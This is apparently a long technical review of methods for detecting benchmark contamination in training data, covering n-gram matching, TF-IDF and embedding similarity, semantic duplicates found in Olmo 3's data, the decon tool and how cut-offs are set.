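Nearly all the records that the word check flagged were linked to a training record, but it found only 58% of the linked records. Of the records it passed, 30.0% were linked. The links were concentrated in the augmented classes, covering every schizophrenia record, 99.5% of anxiety records and 94.7% of depression records. No records about suicidal ideation, a class without altered copies, were linked.

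These misses result more from the choice of measure and cut-off than from a limitation of word counts in general. The dataset did not record which post each copy came from, so the researchers took the original in the same class with the highest TF-IDF cosine to be its parent. The median similarity between copy and inferred parent was above 0.98 in every class, and about 99% of copies scored above 0.8. A TF-IDF check with a cut-off of 0.8 would have found nearly every copy whose parent was in the training set. It might also have flagged many unrelated posts on the same subject, but the researchers did not measure this.

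Five-word runs are much more sensitive to small edits than single words are. A post of 100 different words has 96 such runs, and replacing one word in the middle changes five of them. After three replacements in separate places, the two versions share 81 runs out of 111 distinct ones, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.73 and the pair passes the check. Their unigram cosine is still 0.97.

Some of the inferred parents may be wrong, especially where several originals are almost identical, but this probably has little effect on the 50.2%. Most test records in the augmented classes have at least two relatives, each with an 80% chance of being in the training set. A test record in a group of three, the median size for depression, therefore has a 96% chance of being linked to at least one training record. In a group of eight, the median for anxiety, a link is almost certain.

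To remove the links, the researchers made a grouped split, which keeps all items from one source on the same side. They divided the original posts first, then added altered copies of the training posts to the training set and discarded the other copies. The word check now flagged 83 of 22,380 test posts (0.4%). A check with embeddings flagged another 94. The closest of these were reposts that began with the same long passage and then diverged. Removing every flagged post raised the average F1 across classes only from 0.8436 to 0.8440. The dataset had no record of authors, discussion threads or dates, so posts by the same person could still be in both sets.

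The leaked copies seem to have raised F1 a great deal for schizophrenia, the smallest class. It was close to 1 when altered copies were in both the training and test sets, and between 0.62 and 0.77 for the twelve models trained on the grouped split. Some of that drop could come from the change in test items, since the new test set has only 75 schizophrenia posts, all originals. The paper also cites Hammad and Rababah, who had cut mental-health posts into segments and duplicated examples of rare classes before splitting. Their average F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when they split by original post and duplicated examples only in the training set.

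Numerical data can have the same problem. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a migraine study whose researchers generated synthetic cases before splitting the data. Performance dropped substantially when only the training portion was augmented.

### Reworded and translated test questions

Language models can learn test answers from rewordings too. In 2023, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword MMLU questions and translate them into Chinese. For each of three subjects, they tested detection methods on 100 pairs that each matched a question with its rewording, and on 100 random pairs.

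A search for shared ten-word runs found none of the rewordings in any of the three subjects (an F1 of 0), while its F1 on verbatim copies was between 0.82 and 1. Many natural paraphrases share a ten-word run with their original, but no rewording in this test did, so the zero doesn't estimate how often such a search misses natural paraphrases.

Word counts can pick up some rewordings that long n-grams miss, but the scores are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues give the example of a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, along with a rewording of it. With scikit-learn's tokenizer and stop list, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.64. The two MMLU algebra questions with identical answer options score 0.62 even without those options. A cut-off that caught the duck problem and ignored the algebra questions would have to fall between 0.62 and 0.64.

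Translation removes nearly all the shared words. In Spanish, the MATH problem could be "¿Cuántos enteros positivos de tres cifras son múltiplos de 11?" The only word it shares with the English version is "11", and the similarity is 0.09. Embeddings can match texts across languages if the embedding model has learned both languages. On the Chinese translations, one embedding model had an F1 of 0.18 or less, while another trained on several languages scored at least 0.94. But the multilingual model was not better at everything, and its F1 was only 0.11 on English rewordings of US history questions.

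Yang and colleagues also trained models on the reworded test sets. These are the percentages of correct answers on the original questions:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval (164 programming tasks) | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Training on Chinese translations of the test items instead raised the MMLU score to 80.9. A model can therefore score much higher after training on versions of test items that share almost no words with the originals.

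However, these gains came from extreme exposure to the test items. For MMLU, the models made 16 passes over rewordings of the test set, whereas ordinary training mixes such items with a huge amount of other text. *The Contamination Paradox* cites Bordt and colleagues (2025), who found that leaked test items had little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of data for their size, as leading models usually are. The prompts in the MMLU and GSM8K comparisons also included five worked examples before the extra training but none after it.

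Reworded test problems occur in ordinary training sets. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge likely pairs of training and test items, and found rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by another language model. They also found rewordings of 769 MATH test problems (15.4%) in MathInstruct, which draws partly on MATH's training set.

One of the natural examples is an MMLU question about the meat in a traditional Reuben sandwich. A training text describes the sandwich, including its corned beef, and then asks what the meat is. With scikit-learn's settings, the two questions alone have a similarity of 0.77. Comparing the test question with the whole training text lowers the similarity to 0.47, although the description contains the answer.

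Light rewording accounts for only a small number of extra matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Allowing words with similar meanings, as well as added and missing words, flagged another 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real, of which 18 had small changes such as an extra comma and 11 had different numbers. One of those 11 was a MATH problem about the sum and difference of two numbers, and the web page gave a solution right after its version of the problem.

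Their search keeps word order and can't match "U.S." with "United States", so it would miss heavier paraphrases. Detecting those requires a method that compares the content of whole texts.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently. They searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

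The researchers converted the training texts and the test items to embeddings. For each test item, they took 100 close matches from each of five training datasets and had a language model judge whether each match duplicated the item. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the first had judged to be duplicates.

Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, had at least one duplicate among these matches, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. But the judge assessed up to 500 pairs for each test item. If it wrongly accepted even 1% of unrelated pairs, it would produce about five false duplicates per item, enough to make nearly every item look contaminated.

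Even with embeddings, the search returned a duplicate as the closest match for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. A check that keeps only the best match for each test item can therefore miss a leak further down the list.

Some duplicates have no words in common with the test item. One MBPP task is to write a function for the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is a short piece of C code that defines a function called "VolSphere", and its word-count similarity to the task description is 0. The code is wrong, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but a model could still learn the formula from it.

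Spiesberger and colleagues then applied several published filters to the confirmed pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that some of these filters would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Shared run of 13 words, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
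| MinHash and containment of 13-word runs | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All tested filters together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data for benchmark text, which may have lowered these percentages by removing some of the easiest-to-find duplicates.

None of the filters compares counts of single words, so the table doesn't show how many of the pairs a unigram cosine would find. The nearest evidence comes from duplicates that the researchers generated. In most cases, embeddings separated these duplicates from other pairs better than shared bigrams, shared trigrams or the Jaccard similarity of single tokens did.

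### What models gained from the duplicates

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, along with worked reasoning from a stronger model. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original items in both halves.

MuSR consists of long stories that require reasoning, here murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. For MuSR, the semantic duplicates in this table are new stories generated from the same underlying facts, and for ZebraLogic they are paraphrases. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

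| Benchmark | Training items | Before | Half with duplicates in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

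A gain points to leakage of particular items only if it is larger on the duplicated half. Exact copies of MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied items and 2.4 points on the others. On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model must have learned something about murder mysteries in general or how to reason through them.

The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret because Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set. The Olmo team has since fixed this problem. Reordering the clues, replacing the categories and paraphrasing the text together lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves.

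Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts closest to the test items in embedding space. This left MuSR at 65.3% or 68.6%, depending on the source of the texts, and MBPP at 48.8%, while ZebraLogic fell to 22.9%. They conclude that the gains come from duplication rather than similar subject matter.

That conclusion is too strong for MuSR. The closest texts in Olmo 3's data had a similarity of only about 0.4 to the MuSR stories, and none was a problem of the same kind. Duplicates from one half of the benchmark are a better comparison, because they are the same kind of murder mystery as the other half's items but duplicate none of them. They raised scores on that other half by 20 points.

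A further experiment used a smaller dose. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test item. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, and compared the result with training on the unaltered set. After ten passes through the data, the differences in percentage points were:

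| Model | Items with duplicates | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Here too, most of the gain extended to items without duplicates. The amount of duplication per item is realistic, but murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, while the researchers found none in the Olmo 3 data they searched. For Olmo 3, the gain on items without duplicates appeared only late in training, partly because the comparison model got worse.

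It is unclear whether the gains extend beyond the benchmark. Accuracy on another set of detective stories did not change, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so it was a poor test. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like improved programming ability than leaked answers.

### How different a duplicate can be

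The high duplication rates depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training item listed as its duplicate is to find the largest sum in any stretch of a list of numbers. The same method solves both if a programmer counts each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1, but the training item doesn't include that step.

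By this standard, a textbook on algorithms would contain duplicates of many programming problems. People also prepare for programming competitions by practising standard methods, and few would call that cheating. The researchers classified 63.2% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs as different problems that use the same algorithm. Only 27.1% and 30.4%, respectively, were restatements, paraphrases or translations, including translations between programming languages.

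The filters look better on CodeForces under the narrower definition, which excludes pairs that merely share an algorithm. If all the pairs they removed were restatements, paraphrases or translations, the combined filters caught about 40% of such pairs in CodeForces. In MBPP they would still have caught less than 2%, so word matching misses most rewordings there.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a related objection, that developers may now want to train on every common task instead of preparing models for unfamiliar ones. They accept this aim as legitimate but argue that developers should then say that their test items are not new to the model. They add that a model that fills gaps between known examples may do worse on truly new problems. As with GSM8K's templates, how much this matters depends on what the score is meant to measure.

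### A leak that no text comparison can find

Even a perfect detector of shared content would have missed an error in a well-known result on IMDB film reviews. In 2019, Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported an accuracy of 97.42% for a simple classifier, higher than much larger language models had achieved. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (Bingyu and Arefyev, 2022) reports a bug in the code and a corrected accuracy of 93.68%.

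For each review, the classifier used a learned document vector joined to a vector of weighted n-gram counts. The program built these vectors from two files that listed the reviews in different orders. Both files grouped the reviews into blocks by label and by training or test set, so most test inputs combined vectors from two different reviews with the same label.

This made difficult reviews easier to classify. With either vector alone, the classifier got more than 90% of reviews right, usually with high confidence, and tended to be unsure about the rest. When the program joined half of a difficult review to half of an easy one with the same label, the easy half usually decided the result. The program could not have combined new reviews this way without knowing their labels.

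The label information entered through the way the program assembled the test inputs. This could happen without any training review resembling a test review, so comparing the training and test texts would not have revealed the problem.

Bingyu and Arefyev confirmed the cause by shuffling one of the files. When they shuffled reviews only within each class, in both the training and test sets, accuracy was 97.43%, almost exactly the published figure. When they shuffled across classes, so that the pairing no longer depended on the labels, accuracy fell to 91.64%. When they correctly joined each review's two vectors, the combination was only 0.55 points more accurate than the document vector alone, compared with 4.29 points in the original result.

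## Longer n-grams and rare-word weights in checks on language-model training data

Large language models train on trillions of words, and a leaked benchmark item may be only a few dozen words inside a long document. *Olmo 3* describes a collection of scientific documents, 4.5 million of which have more than 32,000 tokens each. In documents this long, the surrounding words so outnumber those of a copied question that a cosine computed over the whole text can't reveal it.

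Containment avoids this dilution, but it flags too much text when applied to single words. Developers therefore search for runs of consecutive words, which match by chance much less often.

### Rules for matching runs

The simplest rule flags a test item if any 13-word run in it also occurs in the training data. OpenAI's researchers used this rule for GPT-3, with runs as short as eight words for some benchmarks. The tool described in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* still has a default maximum run length of 13 words.

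Other rules give each item a score from 0 to 1, which developers compare with a cut-off. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define several of them:

- The n-gram share is the number of the item's n-grams that occur in the training data, divided by the number of n-grams in the item. Google's researchers used it for their model PaLM, with 8-grams and a cut-off of 70%.
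- The token share is the proportion of the item's tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram.
- The longest match is the length of the longest single run that the item shares with the training data, divided by the length of the item. Singh and colleagues introduced this rule.

The rules can give very different results. Suppose a question has 30 distinct tokens and the minimum run for the scored rules is eight tokens. In the first column below, one training document contains the question with the 15th token replaced. In the second, one contains it with the 10th and 20th tokens replaced. In the last, no document contains the question, but three unrelated documents each happen to contain a different third of it.

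| Rule | Copy with one change | Copy with two changes | Three unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | Match | No match | No match |
| Share of 8-grams | 15/23 = 0.65 | 7/23 = 0.30 | 9/23 = 0.39 |
| Share of tokens | 29/30 = 0.97 | 28/30 = 0.93 | 30/30 = 1.00 |
| Longest match | 15/30 = 0.50 | 10/30 = 0.33 | 10/30 = 0.33 |

Two changes are enough for the 13-gram rule to miss a copy of this length, and one is enough to put the copy below PaLM's 70% cut-off. The token share gives a perfect score to a question that no document contains. The longest match ranks the copy with one change above the coincidence, but scores the copy with two changes the same as the coincidence.

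One remedy is to let a match continue past a few substituted tokens. The check used for Llama 2 allowed four. If two were allowed here, the longest match would cover all of either edited copy, while the coincidental matches would stay short.

### Word order, small edits and short items

Longer n-grams correct some of the errors that come from ignoring word order in single-word counts. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but share no trigrams.

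As with bigrams, the correction is weaker in a long text. Swapping the 10th and 20th tokens of the 30-token question breaks it into the same runs as replacing them, so the token share is still 0.93. Inserting "not" in the middle leaves two runs of 15 tokens, so the 13-gram rule still finds a match. Longer n-grams show that the text has changed, but not whether the change affects the meaning.

Longer n-grams also lose more true matches when someone rewords a text. If an editor changes each word independently with a 10% probability, a single word survives 90% of the time, a 5-gram 59%, an 8-gram 43% and a 13-gram 25%. A full paraphrase may leave no long run of words intact, and published filters removed few of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed.

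Items shorter than n tokens still escape the search altogether. With 13-word runs, these include the ten-word MATH question about multiples of 11.

### Comparing the rules by score gain

Singh and colleagues compared the rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. They had access to the training data of both families. The comparison also included a fourth rule, the token share with an allowance for substitutions.

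No one had a list of the items that had truly leaked, so the researchers needed another way to judge the rules. They used the estimated performance gain, which is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items that a rule leaves unflagged. If a rule flags a share *f* of the items, and the model scores *F* on those and *C* on the rest, then

gain = *f* × *F* + (1 − *f*) × *C* − *C* = *f* × (*F* − *C*)

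For example, a model that scores 70% on flagged items and 50% on the others has a gain of 10 points if half the items are flagged, but only 1 point if 5% are. A large difference in scores therefore produces only a small gain when a small share of items is flagged.

Singh and colleagues call their method ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method). For every model and benchmark, they varied each rule's cut-off and chose the value that gave the largest gain relative to its standard error. They also plotted the gain against the share of items flagged. If the curve rises as a rule flags more items, the model did better on the newly flagged items than on those still unflagged.

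The longest-match rule produced a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. It was the only rule that produced significant gains on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. This fits the coincidental match in the table above, because word problems contain many short phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of", that also occur in unrelated documents.

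The other rules usually did better on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday knowledge. For these tests, the researchers treated the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. A familiar phrase in the correct option can raise that option's probability even if the phrase comes from an unrelated document, and the longest-match rule counts only one such phrase. Singh and colleagues question whether the extra matches should count as contamination.

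For the biggest Llama model, the gains included about 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. Developers of earlier models had mostly reported small effects or none, which the researchers attribute to rules that missed leaked items or flagged harmless ones.

### The length of the run

Singh and colleagues tried n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On nearly every benchmark, searches with n-grams longer than eight tokens missed items on which the models did better than on the rest. In PIQA, 67.9% of the items shared at least one 8-gram with Llama's training data, but only 33.8% shared a 10-gram. The estimated gain for the largest model was also higher with 8-grams.

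PIQA is a poor example because it is one of the benchmarks on which short, unrelated phrases may raise a score, but the researchers report similar results on most of the other benchmarks. They tried no n-grams shorter than eight, so their results don't show whether a length of five or six would have been even better.

The study's tokens are also smaller than words. In one GSM8K problem about assembling toys, the longest match was "cars and 73 motorcycles", which met the eight-token minimum with only four words. Matching an 8-gram in this study is therefore a much looser test than matching eight words, as was done for some benchmarks with GPT-3.

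Two other settings gave less expected results. Counting only n-grams that occurred several times in the training data caused more misses, so single occurrences were worth counting. Allowing up to five substitutions hardly changed which items ranked highest, with a rank correlation of at least 0.978 on every benchmark. The researchers suspect that allowing for added and deleted words would matter more.

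### Whether score gain is a fair test of a detector

The practical reason to judge a rule by score gain is that people check for contamination to find out whether a score is too high. A match that has no effect on the score doesn't change how they should read it.

However, a model can also do better on flagged items because they are easier. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a rule that picks out easy items, but think such a rule is unlikely to do well across many benchmarks. A rule that favours short items could be an exception. The longest-match score divides the length of the match by the length of the item, so a stock phrase of eight tokens scores 0.20 in a 40-token problem and 0.04 in a 200-token one. On GSM8K, the best cut-offs for the Llama models were between 0.10 and 0.12. At 0.11, an eight-token phrase flags any problem of up to 72 tokens, while a 200-token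 problem needs a 22-token match. Short word problems probably take fewer steps to solve, so models could do better on the flagged GSM8K problems without any leakage.

The low cut-offs alone are a reason for doubt. If only a tenth of a problem occurs in the training data, the match is unlikely to include the solution, though it can come from an altered version of the problem. The toy problem has 57 cars and 73 motorcycles, and the matching text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, which looks like a similar word problem with one number changed. The two larger Llama models solved the toy problem and the two smaller ones didn't, which the researchers take as a sign that the match helped. But larger models solve more problems anyway, so one example can't show whether the match made a difference.

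Choosing the cut-off that gives the strongest result also makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The researchers could avoid this by choosing the cut-off on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half. To separate leakage from difficulty, they could check whether items that match only one model family's training data are easier for only that family. This would work best with two families of similar ability, but Llama 1 and Pythia differed in ability.

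Test text copied into the training data can also fail to raise a model's score. Some matching rules flagged up to about 90% of certain benchmarks as appearing in Pythia's training data, but there was no significant gain in score. The ConTAM method treats such matches as false alarms, though the researchers note that the Pythia models may have been too weak to benefit from them. The method can also mistake a legitimate gain for leakage when a training text raises the score by teaching a general skill.

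Score gain is therefore better evidence of which matches go with high scores than of which items leaked. Training one model with the flagged text and another without it comes closer to measuring that text's effect on scores. The developers of Olmo 3 did this with text flagged by their own detector.

### How Olmo 3's check finds a match

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which builds the Olmo models, developed the detector, called decon, for Olmo 3's midtraining. This late stage of training uses 100 billion tokens of selected text. The team focused on it because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

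Decon builds an inverted index of the n-grams in the benchmarks, which are small enough to fit in a computer's memory, and reads through the much larger training data once. It then works in these steps:

1. It takes n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks them up in the index. Most are absent, so it moves on quickly.
2. When it finds one, it notes which benchmark items contain it and reads outwards in both directions, one n-gram at a time.
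3. It keeps a list of the matching n-grams for each item, and drops an item after 11 n-grams that don't match.
4. It stops when no items are left or it reaches the end of the document.

The tolerance for mismatches lets decon continue matching past edits. Sampling at intervals can miss short matches, but not long ones. If decon looks up 5-grams at every fifth position, any shared run of nine tokens must contain one of the sampled 5-grams. Decon doesn't start a search from very common n-grams, because they seldom lead to a real copy.

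This method also reduces coincidental matches from several documents, because all the n-grams that count towards a match must come from one stretch of one training document.

In an example on its page, Ai2's *Decon* scans about 5.2 million documents (30 gigabytes) in just under three minutes and flags 1,851 of them.

### Weighting rare n-grams

Decon then measures how much of the benchmark question occurs in the matching stretch of text. The measure is containment, with each n-gram weighted by its inverse document frequency (IDF), the same kind of rarity weight as in TF-IDF:

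overlap = (sum of the weights of the question's n-grams found in the training text) / (sum of the weights of all the question's n-grams)

Each distinct n-gram counts once. Decon computes the weights while it indexes the benchmarks, so "rare" apparently means that few benchmark items contain the n-gram.

For example, the question "Which of the following metals melts below body temperature?", with the answer "gallium", has seven trigrams. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, "which of the" and "of the following" might each occur in 100 items, and the other five trigrams only in this one. With base-10 logarithms, the two common trigrams would each have a weight of log(1,000/100) = 1 and the other five would each have a weight of log(1,000/1) = 3, for a total of 2 + 15 = 17.

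| Training text | Shared trigrams | Unweighted containment | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the following is a noble gas? | 2 common | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/17 = 0.12 |
| Which one of these metals melts below body temperature? | 3 rare | 3/7 = 0.43 | 9/17 = 0.53 |

Rare-word weights widen the gap in scores between texts that only share an exam phrase and texts that are reworded copies. They also reduce the need for a list of phrases to ignore. But a rare n-gram may not help identify the answer, and rewording a question still removes most of its n-grams.

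### Combining question, answer and passage

An early version of decon failed to remove items from two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD v2 and DROP. The cause for SQuAD v2 was an error in preparing the data, while DROP has short questions about long passages, which the tool handled wrongly. The *Olmo 3* team then changed it to score the parts of each item separately and combine them with these default weights:

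| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and passage | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| Question only | 1.00 | – | – |

Decon gives less weight to a question with fewer than 20 distinct n-grams and more to the other parts. It multiplies the question's weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × (number of distinct n-grams)/20. The gallium question has seven trigrams, so the factor is 0.675, which lowers the question's weight from 0.75 to 0.51 and raises the answer's to 0.49. If "gallium" follows the reworded copy, the score is 0.51 × 0.53 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.76, compared with 0.65 under the original weights. To prevent a common answer from producing a match alone, decon first requires a minimum overlap with the question and requires the answer to be near it.

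According to *Evaluation Dataset Management*, a guide to preparing benchmarks for decon, each answer option in a multiple-choice question usually becomes a separate entry paired with the question. A page that quotes a question with all four options can therefore produce four matches, three of them with wrong answers, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how many questions leaked.

### An inconsistency in the length adjustment

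Short texts are more likely to match by chance, so *Olmo 3* states that they should need stronger matches, but the formula it prints makes long texts harder to flag instead. The formula multiplies the overlap by 1 for lengths up to 20 and by 0.8 for lengths of 50 or more, with the factor falling steadily in between. An overlap of 0.85 would remain 0.85 for a short text but fall to 0.68 for a long one.

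The factor most likely applies to the cut-off instead of the overlap. A short text would then need a perfect match, and a text of 50 tokens or more would need an overlap of only 0.8. The names of the two settings, "perfect_match_decay_start" and "perfect_match_decay_end", also suggest a requirement that starts at a perfect match and then relaxes. *K2-Horizon*, whose developers use a modified version of decon, likewise states that short items must match more closely than long ones.

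The tool's introductory page mentions an adjustable cut-off but gives no formula for length, so it doesn't confirm either version. Anyone reimplementing the check from the printed formula should compare the results with the program's output.

A separate penalty lowers the final score based on the combined length of the question, answer and passage. It makes short texts harder to flag but never applies to perfect matches. *Olmo 3* gives no formula for this penalty, so the score of 0.76 in the gallium example would be lower by an unknown amount.

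### What removal changed in Olmo 3

Decon found large amounts of benchmark text in datasets that other groups had published. Some of these datasets contained complete validation or test sets, with each question and answer inserted into a fixed template.

To measure the effect, *Olmo 3* compares two training runs of 100 billion tokens, one with the flagged text and one without it. Removing the text substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including DROP, SQuAD and a set of mathematics problems, but made little difference on others. The model scored close to zero either way on a set of LeetCode programming problems.

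The GSM8K result is the clearest argument against judging a detector by score gain. Decon found the whole benchmark in the training data, but the model scored higher after it was removed, so judging by score gain would count these complete copies as false alarms. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked copies and the test.

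Leaked test items account for only part of the drops elsewhere. The team used some training examples to measure progress, so it removed text from every part of each benchmark, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP. That would also remove examples the model could legitimately learn from. A comparison that removed only the test items would show how much of the drop came from leakage.

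A good matching rule also finds leaks only in the data that developers apply it to. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model gets rewards for correct answers. Exact copies of long puzzles are among the easiest leaks to find with n-grams, so these copies more likely remained because of a gap in what Olmo 3's developers checked than because of a weakness of n-grams.

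### K2-Horizon's check

In *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), the developers applied this approach to a much larger collection, scanning all the training data for six language models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. They looked up 8-grams in the questions instead of decon's default 5-grams. They searched for 208 benchmarks and removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher for any of the 18 on which they report results.

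They removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches from the 30 datasets for which they give detailed counts. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. They found no matches for the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, or for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

These low rates apply only to close copies. The developers say the check will not find paraphrased or translated items, and there are many ways both could have entered their data. About 10 trillion tokens of the data are synthetic, and it includes rephrased web pages and questions translated into nine languages. About 172,000 of the matches (87%) scored 0.95 or higher, which may be because close copies are the most common kind of leak or because the check misses other kinds.

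The check may miss lighter edits as well. Take a 30-token question with one token replaced in the middle, followed by an exact copy of the answer. Suppose that all its n-grams have equal weight and that the developers kept decon's default weights for questions and answers. Before any adjustment for length, the scores would be:

| Length of n-gram | Question overlap | Combined score | Removed at 0.85? |
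|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21/26 = 0.81 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8 | 15/23 = 0.65 | 0.74 | No |

Changing from 5-grams to 8-grams is therefore enough for the check to miss this copy. The same edit lowers the score less in a longer question. With 100 tokens, the overlap would be 85/93 and the combined score 0.94.

On the same assumptions, an exact copy of a question without its answer would score only 0.75, so it would stay in the training data. That suits developers who count only leaked answers as contamination, but removing leaked questions too would require a lower cut-off or a separate score for the question.

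## Setting a cut-off and following up flagged pairs

A high best-match score is a reason to read a pair of texts, and the cut-off determines how many pairs someone has to read. No single cut-off suits every dataset, so anyone running the check has to set it from their own data.

### Why a cut-off does not carry over

The four fixed test sets that Elangovan and colleagues examined have very different ranges of unigram similarity:

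| Dataset | Score at which the most similar quarter begins | Test items scoring 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| BC3ACT (biomedical abstracts) | 0.32 | 0% |
| BC2GM (biomedical sentences) | 0.38 | 0.9% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.54 | 3.5% |
| ChEMU (chemical patents) | 0.79 | 30% |

A cut-off of 0.75 would flag almost a third of ChEMU and nothing in BC3ACT. Patents often describe reactions in set phrases, so a score of 0.75 may be ordinary in ChEMU even though it would be remarkable among the BC3ACT abstracts.

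The choice of measure matters as much as the subject. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) compared 110 test questions about chess openings with 174 questions generated from training videos. Each test question's best match averaged 0.21 with TF-IDF cosine and 0.39 with Jaccard similarity. The TF-IDF average was only 0.10 against 2,564 passages of the videos' subtitles, even though there were far more texts to match. The passages were up to 220 tokens long, and a short question can't score highly against a text of that length.

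Embedding similarity also needs different cut-offs for different subjects. Yang and colleagues plotted the embedding similarity between questions within each of several MMLU subjects. They found that a cut-off of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would make reworded sociology questions hard to detect, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

Best-match scores can only rise as the training set grows, unless the program recomputes its TF-IDF weights, so a fixed cut-off produces more false alarms. Suppose that an unrelated training item has a one-in-a-million chance *p* of scoring above the cut-off against a given test item. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* training items does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 1,000 test items with no leaks, the expected number of false alarms is then:

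| Training items | False alarms per 1,000 clean test items |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 632 |

Real training items resemble one another, so the number would usually grow more slowly than this. Still, a cut-off that works for a small labelled dataset can be useless on a large web collection.

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the acceptable level of similarity depends on the data and the task, and is higher when the training data are large and varied. This is reasonable if users' texts will resemble the training data as closely as the test items do. Even when a higher level is acceptable, an actual copy of a test item in the training data is still a problem.

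### Clean text as a baseline

The most direct way to interpret a score is to compare it with the scores of clean text. If the dataset records where each item came from, a grouped split can supply the clean text. The same program computes best-match scores for this split, and the cut-off is the score that a chosen share of its test items, such as 5%, exceed.

When AIMed is split so that no document appears in both the training and test sets, its average unigram similarity is still 0.67, so a score of 0.67 in that dataset does not suggest leakage. In BC2GM, by contrast, only 6% of test sentences score 0.5 or higher.

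Apart from leakage, the baseline has to match the real comparison in everything that affects the score, including text length, subject, training-set size, stop list and word weights. Someone should also read the baseline's highest-scoring pairs, because unnoticed reposts among them would raise the cut-off and hide similar copies in the real test set.

Developers of large language models can't easily split their training data again. They can instead use test items written after they stopped collecting training text, as long as the new items are the same kind as the old ones. Some new items will quote older text, so developers need to read the new items' top matches too.

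### Estimating false alarms and misses

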